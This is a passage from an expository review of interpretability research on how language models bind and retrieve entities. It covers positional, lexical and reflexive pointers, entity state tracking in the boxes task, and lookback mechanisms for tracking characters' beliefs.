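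### Why an answer needs a pointer to itself

The model needs the reflexive pointer when a question names the second item in a pair and asks for the first, as in "Who loves tea?". Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so Tim's vector cannot contain the fact that he loves tea, and a search for a token tagged with "tea" would not find him. The pointer looks redundant when the model could search for "Ann" directly.

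However, the vector at "tea" can record something about Tim. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that the model copies a pointer to Tim into that vector. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model attends to the first "tea" and copies the pointer from there. The pointer then moves to the last token, where the model uses it to find Tim's token and copy the name. The box text also requires such a pointer, because each fruit comes before its box and the question names the box.

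Blocking attention gave results that fit this account, in which a reflexive search must first retrieve its pointer from the list, while a lexical search needs only the word in the question. When the answer came first in its pair, stopping the queried word from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it cut accuracy to 6%, even when this was done only in layers 8 to 12. When the answer came second, blocking the queried word's attention to every entity in the list, at every layer, still left accuracy at 90%.

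The saved vector might have contained the answer instead of a pointer, since either would make the model output "pie". To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text's answer to a word that the first text lacks, such as "cod". A vector that already held the answer would make the model output "cod", whereas a pointer to "cod" would have no match in the first text. Gemma 2 2B did not output "cod", but it did when they patched one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer.

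### Confusion in the middle of the list

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined nearly all of Gemma 2 2B's answers when the patched signal indicated the first or last group, but only about 20% when it indicated a group in the middle. There, the model relied instead on reflexive retrieval when the answer came first in its group, on lexical retrieval when it came last, and on a mixture of the two when it came in between. Many of the remaining answers matched none of the three mechanisms' predictions but came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated. For example, if the signal indicated the ninth group, the model might answer from the eighth or tenth.

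The pattern held on two tasks in nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and on all ten tasks in two of those models. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) replicated it in Gemma 2 2B, where the positional account again worked well at the edges of the list and poorly in the middle. Linear probes on the model's vectors could also identify the place of the first and last groups but mixed up the middle ones. They made more of these errors as the list grew.

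These patched answers overstate how often a model goes wrong. The patch makes the three signals point to different groups, whereas in an ordinary text they all point to the same one. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made the positional signal point to the same answer as one of the others, the model consistently gave that answer. An imprecise positional signal therefore causes an error only if the other signals also fail. The researchers made them fail by patching in pointers to words that were not in the text. The model then relied on position, and its answers scattered around the group that the positional signal indicated.

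They summarised the behaviour in a formula for the score of the answer in group i:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref · 1[i = i_R]

The positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate groups i_P, i_L and i_R. The expression 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each raise the score of only one group. N is a bell curve centred on i_P. Its width σ and the weights w_lex and w_ref depend on the place in the list.

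Suppose σ is 0.5 at the start of the list and 3 in the middle (illustrative values). At the start, the positional signal contributes 14% as much to the neighbouring group as to the indicated one. In the middle, it contributes 95% as much, and the peak of the curve is only a sixth as high, so a modest lexical or reflexive signal can determine the answer.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B's answer probabilities, averaged over 150 patches for each combination of i_P, i_L and i_R. On combinations not used for fitting, the predicted and actual distributions had a similarity of 0.95, where 1 means identical. Replacing the bell curve with a spike on one group lowered the similarity to 0.85. A spike at the indicated position, without the other two signals, scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for treating all 20 groups as equally likely. Their reported "95% agreement" is a similarity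 between averaged distributions, so the formula may predict fewer than 95% of individual answers.

### Number of entities or length of text?

A list of 20 groups is also a longer text than a list of five, and length alone could make the order of the groups harder to recover. To test this, Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until they were as long as the 20-group lists. The results stayed close to those for the unpadded lists, so the number of groups mattered more than the length of the text.

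In the extreme case of 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism did weaken, and the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this could help explain the "lost in the middle" effect, where models often do worse on information in the middle of long inputs.

That effect depends on the task. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test of long-text comprehension, accuracy on word- and paragraph-level tasks was lowest when the answer was in the middle, but most models did best in the middle when restoring a missing sentence. *MGAL* attributes this to surface cues, because sentences in the middle of a document tend to state concrete facts about people and things mentioned nearby. This would fit a model that relies on lexical matches where its positional information is weak, though the benchmark did not test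 mechanisms.

### Why later places are harder to tell apart

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) explains the blur geometrically. For example, a question about Petra or Freya might follow a list that begins "Petra eats the buckwheat. Freya eats the amaranth." The vector at the end of the prompt differs between the two questions, and this difference depends partly on the names. Averaging the difference over many lists with different names leaves the step from the first fact to the second, which all the lists share.

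Zhou calculated such a step for every pair of places in four-fact lists and added it to questions about new lists. Qwen2.5 7B then answered from the intended fact in 84% of cases, Gemma 3 4B in 54% and Llama 3.1 8B in 36%. Random steps of the same length almost never worked.

These places are counted by fact rather than by name. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear.", Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. For questions where the two places differ in this way, the vectors were closer to the average for the fact's place than to the average for the name's place at least 96% of the time in all three models.

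In lists of up to eight facts, the average vectors for successive places form a chain whose links get shorter. Zhou shows why this makes errors more likely. Suppose a question moves the model's state to the right place plus random noise with standard deviation σ in every direction, and the model reads the nearest place. If d is the distance from the right place to its closest neighbour and there are n places, then

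1 − (n − 1) · Q(d/2σ) ≤ P(right place) ≤ 1 − Q(d/2σ)

where Q(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. With eight places and d = 4σ, the model reads the right place between 84% and 98% of the time. If d shrinks to 2σ, it does so at most 84% of the time.

The measurements fit this well. Within each model, the distance to the nearest neighbour accounted for 82% of the variation in how well steps to a place worked. In Qwen, steps to the first fact worked 82% to 95% of the time. The success rate fell towards the middle and, in most lists, rose slightly at the end, perhaps because the last fact has a neighbour on only one side.

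Zhou concludes that models represent the fact a question asks about by its order of mention, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a mixture of mechanisms. The difference probably comes from the experiments. Zhou took the steps from lists with other names and foods, so any lexical or reflexive pointer in them would match nothing in the new list. The experiments therefore measure what position can do alone. Zhou agrees that models also use the other mechanisms in long lists.

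Interference between entries may also occur outside retrieval. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that a sentence describing the removal of an object from one box also lowered the scores of objects in other boxes. This effect was much smaller when the prompt included two worked examples.

### When similar names compete

A model that relies less on position has to rely more on names and contents, which could make it more likely to confuse entities with similar names. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, tested this with models that encode token position in different ways. In standard models, attention compares vectors that have been rotated by an angle that depends on each token's position, so the strength of a match depends on the distance between the tokens. All nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied do this the same way at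 every layer. Newer hybrid designs vary the rotation from layer to layer. Some keep it in layers that attend only to nearby tokens and omit it in layers that attend to the whole text.

Enouen and Galhotra repeated the patching test with 20 groups on 22 models and divided the number of positional answers by the number of lexical and reflexive ones. The ratio was at least 0.59 in all 13 standard models and at most 0.53 in all nine hybrids, which included Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The ratio excludes near misses, because only answers from exactly the indicated place count, so it understates the influence of position in both kinds of model.

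These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models with 665 million parameters and the same training. The first uses rotation in every layer, and every layer attends to the whole text. The second limits half its layers to the nearest 128 tokens. The third does the same and also removes the rotation from the layers that still attend to the whole text. The ratio was 0.30 in the first model, 0.40 in the second and 0.14 in the third. A linear probe for a box's place in the list was right 94.8% of the time in the first model and 82.7% in the third, while a probe for the object in the box was right about 99% of the time in both.

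They then hid numbers in long essays, gave each number a four-word label, such as "daughter-others-prop-sudo", and asked the model for the number that belonged to one of four labels. The table compares this task with two others in which the model must return several numbers but need not reject any competitors. All scores are percentages, for texts of about 16,000 tokens.

| Task | Rotation everywhere | Half the layers local | Local layers, no rotation in the rest |
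|---|---|---|---|
| One of four labels, no words in common | 97.0 | 92.6 | 88.2 |
| One of four labels, two words in common | 84.6 | 75.4 | 57.4 |
| One of four labels, three words in common | 70.8 | 60.2 | 52.6 |
| All numbers for one label | 35.0 | 44.0 | 80.8 |
| Numbers for several labels | 35.0 | 38.4 | 85.7 |

The third design was much better at collecting everything relevant but worse at choosing between similar labels. On texts twice as long, at least 82% of its errors on the label task were numbers that belonged to other labels, which is a binding failure. Enouen and Galhotra attribute the trade-off to the shift away from position. This can only partly explain it, because the second design also did worse than the first on all the label tasks, even though its retrieval relied on position at least as much.

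### Two characters at one token

*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) tests whether the vector at a single token can hold the attributes of several entities at once. The researchers generated 10,000 texts that each describe eight characters. Every character gets four sentences that imply one of 15 traits, such as patience or curiosity. They ran Qwen3-32B on the texts and saved the vectors at the full stops from layer 45 of 64.

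An ordinary probe gives one answer per vector, so it cannot name a different trait for each character. Bogdan and Lindsey therefore trained several linear classifiers, which they call slots, together with a router for each character that chooses between them. For character e and the vector h_t at position t, the multi-slot probe calculates

α_e = softmax(R_eᵀ h_t)

z_k = W_kᵀ h_t

p_e = softmax(Σ_k α_e,k · z_k)

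Here z_k contains slot k's scores for the 15 traits, α_e,k is the weight that character e's router gives to slot k, and p_e contains the predicted trait probabilities. Training adjusts the matrices R and W together, and the researchers do not specify which slot should read which character.

The slots specialised anyway, according to how recently each character had been described. Just after the text described Bob, who came after Alice, Bob's router selected one slot and Alice's router selected another. Once the text had moved on to Carol, Carol's router selected Bob's old slot and Bob's router selected Alice's. Bogdan and Lindsey call these the current-entity and prior-entity slots. The probe decoded the current character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait well. It was less accurate for characters further back, except for the first character in the list, whose trait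 could still be decoded long afterwards.

Accuracy across all characters and positions was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two, 54.2% with three and 56.3% with four, the number used in the main analysis. These figures are low because they include every character described so far. If each character's trait is drawn independently, a probe that always read the current and previous characters' traits correctly, and gave one of those two traits for every other character, would score about 46%, which is close to the two-slot result.

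The probe as a whole is not linear, because the routers' weights depend on the vector. But separate linear probes for each character and position showed a similar pattern, so the routers did not create it.

The two slots use nearly separate directions, with a correlation of only 0.11 between their weights. The code for the previous character's trait is also not just a rotated copy of the other slot's code. Rotation would preserve the similarities between traits, so if "brave" and "ambitious" were close in one slot, they would also be close in the other. Bogdan and Lindsey calculated the similarity of every pair of traits within each slot, and the two sets of similarities had a correlation of only 0.34. Noise in the fitted weights would lower both correlations, so the true codes may be somewhat more alike.

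The same two slots appeared when a user and an assistant took turns describing characters. The slots also make binding failures harder to identify. A probe that detects "patient" while the model processes text about Bob may have found Alice's trait in the prior-entity slot, in which case the model has not bound the trait to the wrong character.

### Readable but not used for recall

Bogdan and Lindsey then tested whether the model uses the copy of Alice's information at Bob's tokens. They gave it lists of six characters with one trait each and asked four kinds of question, with 200 trials of each. One list begins "Zed is strong. Alice is tall. Bob is cool." and continues with Carol, David and Elaine. For each question, they changed the information either at the character's own tokens or at the next character's tokens.

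| Question | Change at the character's own tokens | Change at the next character's tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Who came after Alice? | Large effect | Clear effect |
| Do any neighbours have opposite traits? | Unclear | Clear effect |
| Is anyone tall? | Clear effect | Almost none |
| What is the tall character's name? | Clear effect | None |

For the first question, they used a second list with Alice and Carol swapped, so that David came after Alice. They copied only the vectors at Bob's and David's tokens from this list into the original run. Bob's and David's sentences are the same in both lists, but their vectors differ in what they record about the preceding characters. The patch raised the score of "David" relative to "Bob". Most of the effect came from the keys, which help determine which tokens attention heads attend to. The model therefore seems to find Bob by searching for a token whose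 previous character is Alice.

Bogdan and Lindsey used steering to study the question about opposites, because patching Bob's tokens from a list in which Alice had the opposite trait would have copied any record of the conflict along with Alice's trait. They averaged the vectors at tokens that follow a character with a given trait. At the token "cool", they added a small multiple of the average for "the previous character is uncool" and subtracted the same multiple of the average for "the previous character is tall". This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and the reverse change made it less likely. The steering worked only when applied to the input to the feedforward blocks, which can combine the two characters' traits at one position. Steering at Alice's tokens raised the score of "yes" in both directions, so that effect probably reflects general disruption.

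The last two questions produced the paper's main finding. The researchers could make the model say that someone was tall by patching in Alice's tokens from a list where she was tall. Patching in Bob's tokens from the same list had almost no effect, though those tokens should have contained the information that the previous character was tall. When the question was who was tall, patching in Alice's and Carol's tokens from a list with their traits swapped changed the answer, but patching in Bob's and David's did not.

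The question about order makes these null results more convincing, because it shows that patches at Bob's tokens can carry usable information about Alice. But Alice's tokens were still available in every test, and the model may have used those instead. Blocking attention to them would show whether the model can use the copy at Bob's tokens. The evidence that the answer was readable at Bob's tokens also comes from the probes for long descriptions, whereas the patching used one-word traits in short lists.

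### Two bindings on one word

If models do not retrieve facts from the prior-entity slot, they should struggle with sentences that put two bindings in the same place. Bogdan and Lindsey wrote 100 texts like this one:

"Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks."

Each text came with four questions, such as what Bob prepares (drinks), and the model had to name the object immediately, without writing out any reasoning. When the model reads "Alice prepares", the text has not yet specified what she prepares. The first token where the model can store this is "food", which is also the first where it can store what Bob consumes. The model therefore stands to benefit from storing both bindings there.

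Guessing between the two objects gives 50%. A model that stored one binding per object and guessed the other would score 75%, so scores up to that level are not evidence of success. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B, also made frequent errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently.

Two controls suggest that the shared object caused the difficulty. When every binding had its own sentence ("Alice prepares food. Bob consumes food."), most models were almost perfect. They also did much better on "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob". That sentence also has two people and one object, but the object comes first, so the model can store each binding at a different name.

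How the two successful models do this is unknown, because Bogdan and Lindsey could test only the models' answers. The models might store both bindings at "food", either as two combined vectors (one for Alice preparing, one for Bob consuming) or in two slots. They might also spread the bindings over "food" and the full stop after it. Or they might record at "prepares" that Bob prepares something in the second sentence, and look up that sentence's object only when they reach the question. Models that write out their reasoning have an easier option. They can restate the text as separate sentences before they answer, and Bogdan and Lindsey note that reasoning models often do this.

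## Does a model keep track when an entity's state changes?

In most of the texts so far, every fruit stays in its box. When things move, the text still contains the old pairings, and a model that retrieves one of them gives an outdated answer. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, built a test for this, known as the boxes task. A small version reads:

"The apple is in Box A, the pear is in Box B, the fig is in Box C. Put the plum into Box B. Remove the pear from Box B. Move the apple in Box A to Box B. Box B contains the"

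| After | Box A | Box B | Box C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | apple | pear | fig |
| Put the plum into Box B | apple | pear, plum | fig |
| Remove the pear from Box B | apple | plum | fig |
| Move the apple to Box B | empty | plum, apple | fig |

The full test has seven boxes with up to three objects each, and up to 12 operations. An answer is correct only if it names everything in the box and nothing else.

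A model can answer a question about Box C by copying the first sentence if the box's contents haven't changed, so Kim and Schuster report accuracy by the number of operations that affected the queried box. GPT-3 mostly repeated the initial contents. GPT-3.5 was still right more than a quarter of the time after seven changes, and they attributed this ability to its training on computer code. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal, 2024) supported this explanation by comparing models with versions that had extra training on code. The extra training clearly helped the larger Llama 2 models and DeepSeek, but it helped the 7B version of Llama 2 only slightly.

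The original Llama 7B answered correctly for 98% of the boxes that had not changed and 4% of those that had. Extra training on arithmetic had helped the same model a lot when nothing moved, but it raised accuracy on the changed boxes only from 4% to 6%. Retrieving a binding therefore seems to be a different skill from updating one.

The distinction also weakens the early probing result of Li, Nye and Andreas, whose probes recovered the state of about 75% of entities in one test. Kim and Schuster reanalysed that result and found that 88% of the cases were trivial, because the entity had not changed or had ended up empty. The probes were right in 3% of the remaining cases.

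### While reading, or when the question arrives?

In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues investigate how models handle these changes. A model might keep a running record of all the boxes as it reads, like the rows of the table above. Or it might gather what the text says about Box B only after the question names that box.

To separate these, they trained two sets of linear probes at the query position, with one probe per object for 100 objects in each set. The first set tested for a running record by predicting which of the seven boxes held each object, if any. The second tested for last-minute gathering by predicting only whether each object was in the queried box. In CodeLlama-13B, a version of Llama 2 with extra training on code, the probes for all boxes stayed below 0.3 on the objects mentioned in the text, where chance is about 0.12. The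 probes for the queried box reached almost 0.9. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

The 0.9 accuracy overstates how well the probes do. If the questions cover all seven boxes equally, a mentioned object is in the queried box at most one time in seven, so a probe that always answered "no" would be right at least 86% of the time. It is more informative that the probes found 63% of the objects in the queried box, and that 57% of the objects they predicted would be there were there. Guessing among the mentioned objects would be right at most 14% of the time, so the query position does contain information about the queried box.

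The model could still keep a running record despite the low score for the other boxes, because it doesn't need to copy the whole record to the query position. It could store the contents of Box B at the "B" of each sentence that changes them. Tang and colleagues probed those tokens too, but the probes found only 29% of the objects in the box, and only 13% of their positive predictions were correct. However, they tested only the last layer, which may no longer hold what the model computed earlier. They have good evidence that the model gathers a box's contents only when queried, but it could still keep a partial record in the middle layers.

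Even at the query position, the model might replay the changes in order, with the pear in an early layer, then the pear and plum, and so on. Probes for earlier contents should then peak in earlier layers. They did not. They peaked at about the same depth as probes for the final contents and were less accurate, as one would expect if the model processes all the operations in parallel. (They can still beat chance because successive states share many objects.)

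Tang and colleagues conclude that models solve a fundamentally sequential task with a non-sequential strategy, but their version of the task does not require a running record. As long as there is only one of each object, the last sentence that mentions an object determines where it is. To list the contents of Box B, a model can use attention to search in parallel for the objects whose last mention puts them there.

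Kim and Schuster also tested a harder version, with sentences such as "Move the contents of Box A to Box B". These do not name the objects, so the model has to know what Box A contains at that point. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell quickly towards the random baseline as the number of operations grew. T5, a smaller model they trained on the task, made almost all of its errors on sentences like this. Such sentences would be a better test of whether models ever keep a running record.

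### Putting an object into a box

For "put", the model largely reuses the mechanism that retrieves a box's original contents. Tang and colleagues traced both cases in CodeLlama-13B and found the same four-stage arrangement of attention heads that Prakash and colleagues described for boxes that never change. The two mechanisms shared many of the heads near the end of the process. The heads that first link an object to its box were mostly different, but the researchers could swap them between the two mechanisms with little loss.

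They also tested whether the two mechanisms send the same kind of signal, using pairs of texts like these.

| | Original text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Description | apple in Box 1, jade in Box 2 | cake in Box 3, orange in Box 1 |
| Put | map into Box 3, photo into Box 1 | pear into Box 1, pin into Box 3 |
| Contents of Box 1 | apple, photo | orange, pear |

In the second text, the contents of Box 1 come second in the description and first among the additions. If the middle-layer vector at the query position encodes these list positions, copying it from the second text into the original text should make the model answer "jade" and "map", and it often did.

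Tang and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of the vector that had this effect. The part they found for described objects worked just as well for added ones, and vice versa. The model therefore stores an added object as one more entry in the same list. However, in texts with a single "put", CodeLlama-13B gave the complete contents only 19% of the time, even though its first word was a correct object 91% of the time. It usually named only the original objects or only the new ones.

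### Removing an object from every box

Removal is harder to study because the correct output leaves a word out. Tang and colleagues compared each object's logit with its logit in the same text without the "remove" sentence. Adding the sentence raised the logits of most objects in the text, but it raised the removed object's logit least, so that object fell in the ranking. An object also fell, though by less, when it was removed from a box the question did not ask about.

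This suggested that the model marks the object as removed without recording which box it was removed from. To find the mark, they trained a probe for each object-box pair to predict whether the object had never been in the box, was in it, or had been removed from it. In a sentence such as "Remove the pear from Box B", the probes could detect the removal at both "pear" and "B", and were more accurate at "B".

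They then erased the probes' directions at one token, one layer at a time, in texts where the model had answered correctly. Erasing the tag at "pear" in an early layer made the model name the pear again. Erasing it at "B" did not, and neither did erasing it there in many layers at once, reversing it, or strengthening the signal that the pear was still there.

So the tag is easiest to decode at the box token, but the one that affects the answer is at the object token. The null result at "B" shows only that the model does not need the tag there, since the tag at "pear" was still in place and could have suppressed the pear alone. Erasing the tag at "pear" restored the object, so the tag at "B" is apparently not sufficient either, unless the erasure also prevented the tag at "B" from forming.

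Removal is global because the useful tag is at "pear", which the model processes before "from Box B", so the tag cannot record which box is named. This doesn't matter in the original boxes task, because no object is ever in two boxes.

For "put", by contrast, the box token matters. Erasing the signal at that token that marks the object as present made the model omit the new object but still name the original ones. "Move" behaves like a "remove" followed by a "put". How the removal tag lowers the object's score is still unknown. Tang and colleagues tested whether the tag passes the object's position in the list to later layers, but patching the whole "remove" sentence produced the predicted answer only about 15% of the time.

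### Three predicted failures

A global tag should cause errors in kinds of text that the boxes task does not include. Tang and colleagues wrote 300 texts for each of three such kinds. The table shows how often the model wrongly left out the object and how often erasing the tag at the object token then brought it back.

| Case | CodeLlama-13B: left out | Brought back | Llama-3.1-70B: left out | Brought back |
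|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hat is in Box 3. Remove the hat from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 84% | 66% | 49% | 59% |
| There is a pill in Box 0 and another in Box 3. Remove the pill from Box 0. What is in Box 3? | 56% | 73% | 27% | 74% |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. Put the peach in Box 0. What is in Box 0? | 62% | 24% | 1% | 50% |

The two pills are the clearest test because the text is unambiguous and the model only has to apply the removal to one box to answer correctly. By contrast, a sensible reader told to remove a hat from a box that does not contain it might decide that the writer had named the wrong box.

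These models sometimes leave out objects for other reasons, so the error rates alone do not show that the tag is responsible. Better evidence comes from erasing the tag, which brought back about three-quarters of the missing pills in both models, though that figure is for whichever layer worked best.

Erasing the tag helped much less when the text put the peach back. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model must also work out which operation came last, and that erasing the tag doesn't fix this. The larger model almost never made this error, so its 50% repair rate is based on only a few texts. It apparently takes the order of operations into account here, though it often ignores which box a removal applies to.

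The mechanism does not come from training on code, since the relative suppression also appeared in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, which Tang and colleagues classify as models without code training. The suppression was absent in Llama-2-7B.

### Small models that combine updates layer by layer

Transformers can learn to process state changes through their layers if the task requires it. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models to follow repeated rearrangements of three or five objects. In this task, an object's last mention alone doesn't determine its final position. If the instructions are to swap the first and second cups and then the second and third, a cup's final position depends on both swaps.

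The obvious method would apply one rearrangement per layer, but then a sequence of 100 would need about 100 layers. The models instead combined neighbouring rearrangements. If a_t is the rearrangement at step t, the vector at that step after layer l represents

a_(t−2^l+1) … a_t

which is the combined effect of the last 2^l steps. After one layer, the vector at step 8 covers steps 7 and 8. After two layers it covers steps 5 to 8, and after three it covers all eight. Seven layers are enough for 100 steps. Until the last of these layers, the vector does not represent the current order of the objects at all, only how a stretch of steps would change any order.

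Probes and patching both supported this account. The share of steps at which a probe could read the current order grew roughly exponentially with depth. In the patching test, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement and then restored the original vectors from the start of the sequence up to some point. The distance they had to restore before the original answer returned also grew exponentially with depth.

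Some models also used a shortcut. Any order results from either an even or an odd number of swaps, and a model can work out which by counting. For three objects, this narrows the six possible orders to three. These models worked out early whether the number was even or odd and found the rest by combining steps. They generally did worse on longer sequences than models without the shortcut.

These results are compatible with last-minute gathering in the boxes task. Li and colleagues trained their models to output the current order after every step, while a model reading about boxes does not need to work out the contents of Box C until someone asks. Tang and colleagues add that their operations name the objects, so the model can retrieve them directly. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same method for situations described in ordinary language.

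### Larger models, longer texts and written reasoning

How well a model appears to track changes depends heavily on the kind of change tested. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) used short stories in which characters carry objects from place to place. A model with 410 million parameters matched human accuracy (75% to 79%), and two models with about 70 billion were almost perfect. But the questions were about where an object ended up, which its last mention usually gives. Listing everything in a box is harder, because the model has to find several objects and leave out those that have been removed.

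*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) directly compares different kinds of change, in texts with up to 64,000 updates. Variables that keep their value (x = 4) are the easiest to track. Others get a new stated value (x = 2), change by an amount (x = x + 5) or swap values with another variable. Moving a named object to a named box is like giving a variable a new stated value, and the task of Li and colleagues is like tracking a series of swaps.

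Claude Opus 5.5, two GPT-6 models and Gemini 3.8 Flash did well on constant and newly stated values, but fell to chance on the other two kinds once the text reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Two 7B models were right about 90% of the time on newly stated values but did no better than chance on swaps at any length. Architecture is part of the problem. Small transformers trained directly on swaps did not fully learn them even at the lengths used in training, while models with recurrent layers, which update a fixed-size memory as they read, learned them at those lengths.

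Models can also fail at simple overwriting when a text updates a value many times. *Unable to Forget* (2025) found that, as the number of updates grew, wrong answers shifted from recent values to much older ones. In all 39 models tested in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026), old information interfered with the recall of new information more than the reverse. A model that gathers its answer at the end risks such errors because every earlier statement is still available to attention. *When Context Changes* (2026) therefore treats these errors as competition between old and new associations.

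A model can keep track of changes better if it writes out the state after each one. In *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025) described three people standing in a line and swapping places, then asked whether one was to the left or right of another. When Llama 3 70B answered directly, it was right 82% of the time after one swap, but mostly close to the 50% expected from guessing after two or more. When it wrote out its reasoning, it was right 72% to 90% of the time for up to ten swaps. Writing out its reasoning also helped GPT-3.5 after one swap, but with more swaps it was soon guessing again, so the method helps only if the model gets the individual steps right. GPT-4o was right at least 96% of the time at every number of swaps tested, even when it answered directly.

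In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to write down each state, then examined their internal computation. At every step, the model only needed to combine the last written state with the next update. Feedforward blocks performed most of this computation, and most neurons in the last block responded to combinations of state and update that lead to the same new state. These models handled sequences a hundred times longer than their number of layers, because they could use all their layers again after writing each state.

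Tang and colleagues offer another explanation, that writing helps because it shortens the text over which a model must preserve its tags. This does not fit their results on removal, where the tag at the box token fades over a long text but the model does not seem to use it. The explanation may apply to "put", where the signal at the box token does affect the answer.

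## How does a model represent who observed what?

Suppose Alice puts the apple in Box A and leaves the room, and Bob then moves it to Box B. A model can tell where the apple is from the last sentence that mentions it. To tell where Alice thinks it is, the model needs the earlier location. To answer both questions, it has to keep both locations available and link the move to Bob but not to Alice, who didn't see it.

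Psychologists have used such stories since 1983 to test theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the best language models match humans on many of these tests, but that small changes to a story can make them fail.

### Pointers to a drink

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, answers questions about what characters believe. The stories in its dataset, CausalToM, are made from four templates with varying names, objects and contents. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. Unless the text says otherwise, neither sees what the other does, so the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown". Characters may not know what a container holds,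 but they never hold a false belief about it.

The explanation rests on an operation that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model makes two copies of one piece of information. It stores the first copy, the address, at an earlier token, next to something it may need later (the payload). The second copy, the pointer, goes to the later token that needs the payload. An attention head at position t gives position s a weight proportional to

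exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

where q_t is the query vector, k_s is the key vector and d is their length. The pointer contributes to the query and the address to the key. When the two match, the head attends to the earlier token and copies the payload.

The first lookback links a character, an object and a drink by their order of mention. The token "coffee" carries the address "second character, second object" and the payload "second drink". A question about Carla and the cup produces a matching pointer at the last token, and that pointer fetches "second drink". The next lookback uses "second drink" as its pointer and fetches the word "coffee".

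Prakash and colleagues tested these steps by patching vectors while the model answered a question about Carla's cup. The vectors patched at the drink words came from the same story with its two sentences swapped. The other vectors came from a story that mentions Carla and her cup first and has new drinks, so that the answer is "tea".

| Vectors replaced | Layers where this works | New answer |
|---|---|---|
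| Names of characters and objects, with the drink words' vectors held fixed | 20–34 | beer |
| The words "beer" and "coffee" | 33–38 | beer |
| Last token | 34–52 | beer |
| Last token | after 56 | tea |

Patching the drink words leaves the text unchanged but gives "beer" the address of the second pair, so Carla's pointer now leads to "beer". Patching the names changes the pointer instead. If the drink words' vectors are not held fixed during that patch, the address changes too and the answer stays "coffee", as expected under this account.

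The third row is the most informative, because "beer" is the right answer in neither story. At those layers, the last token seems to hold "first drink", and the model retrieves whichever drink comes first in the current story. After layer 56, the last token holds the drink itself, and the patch produced "tea" in all 80 test pairs.

A further test suggests that the model uses the information about Carla, even though the cup alone identifies the coffee in this example. When the question paired a character with the other character's object, the model answered "unknown". After the researchers swapped only the characters' ordering information, it named the drink.

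### When one character watches the other

If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, he should know about the coffee. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model then uses a third lookback. It creates a tag at the sentence about visibility, where the tag serves as the address, and copies the tag to later tokens as a pointer. When the model processes the question, it can use this pointer to retrieve information about Carla.

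Prakash and colleagues patched vectors from a story where the character could see the other character's actions into one where the character could not. Patching the visibility sentence changed the model's answer from "unknown" to the drink at layers 10 to 23, and patching the question and answer tokens did so after layer 31. Neither patch worked alone between those ranges, but patching both sets of tokens together worked from layer 10 onwards. Prakash and colleagues infer that a single patch leaves the pointer and the address mismatched in the layers between. The gap could also arise if the model copied the information gradually, so that neither patch carried enough of it.

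It is also uncertain what this lookback fetches. Blocking attention between sentences suggested that it fetches the observed character's place in the order of mention. But with two characters, Bob can observe only Carla, so the result doesn't distinguish "the second character" from "the other character."

In larger stories with three characters, three objects and three drinks, all three models in the study succeeded when nobody could see anyone else, but none succeeded consistently when the text said who could see whom. The researchers examined the mechanism only in the first case, and only in Qwen2.5-14B. The order of mention may matter less in longer stories, as it did in the long lists that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested.

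The two-character results did carry over to Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. Those two and Llama-3-70B were the only models of the 15 tested to exceed 80% accuracy both with and without visibility sentences, so the mechanism has been shown only in models that are good at the task. Prakash and colleagues also found preliminary evidence for it in BigToM, a dataset that does include false beliefs. In Llama-3-70B, patches on BigToM worked at similar layers, but different directions held the information.

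### Probes for a character's belief

In one BigToM story, Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B such stories, each followed by a statement about the situation, such as what the pitcher contains, and trained linear probes on the output of each attention head. Probes on many heads predicted whether the statement was true. Most probes did no better than chance at predicting whether it matched the character's belief, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate.

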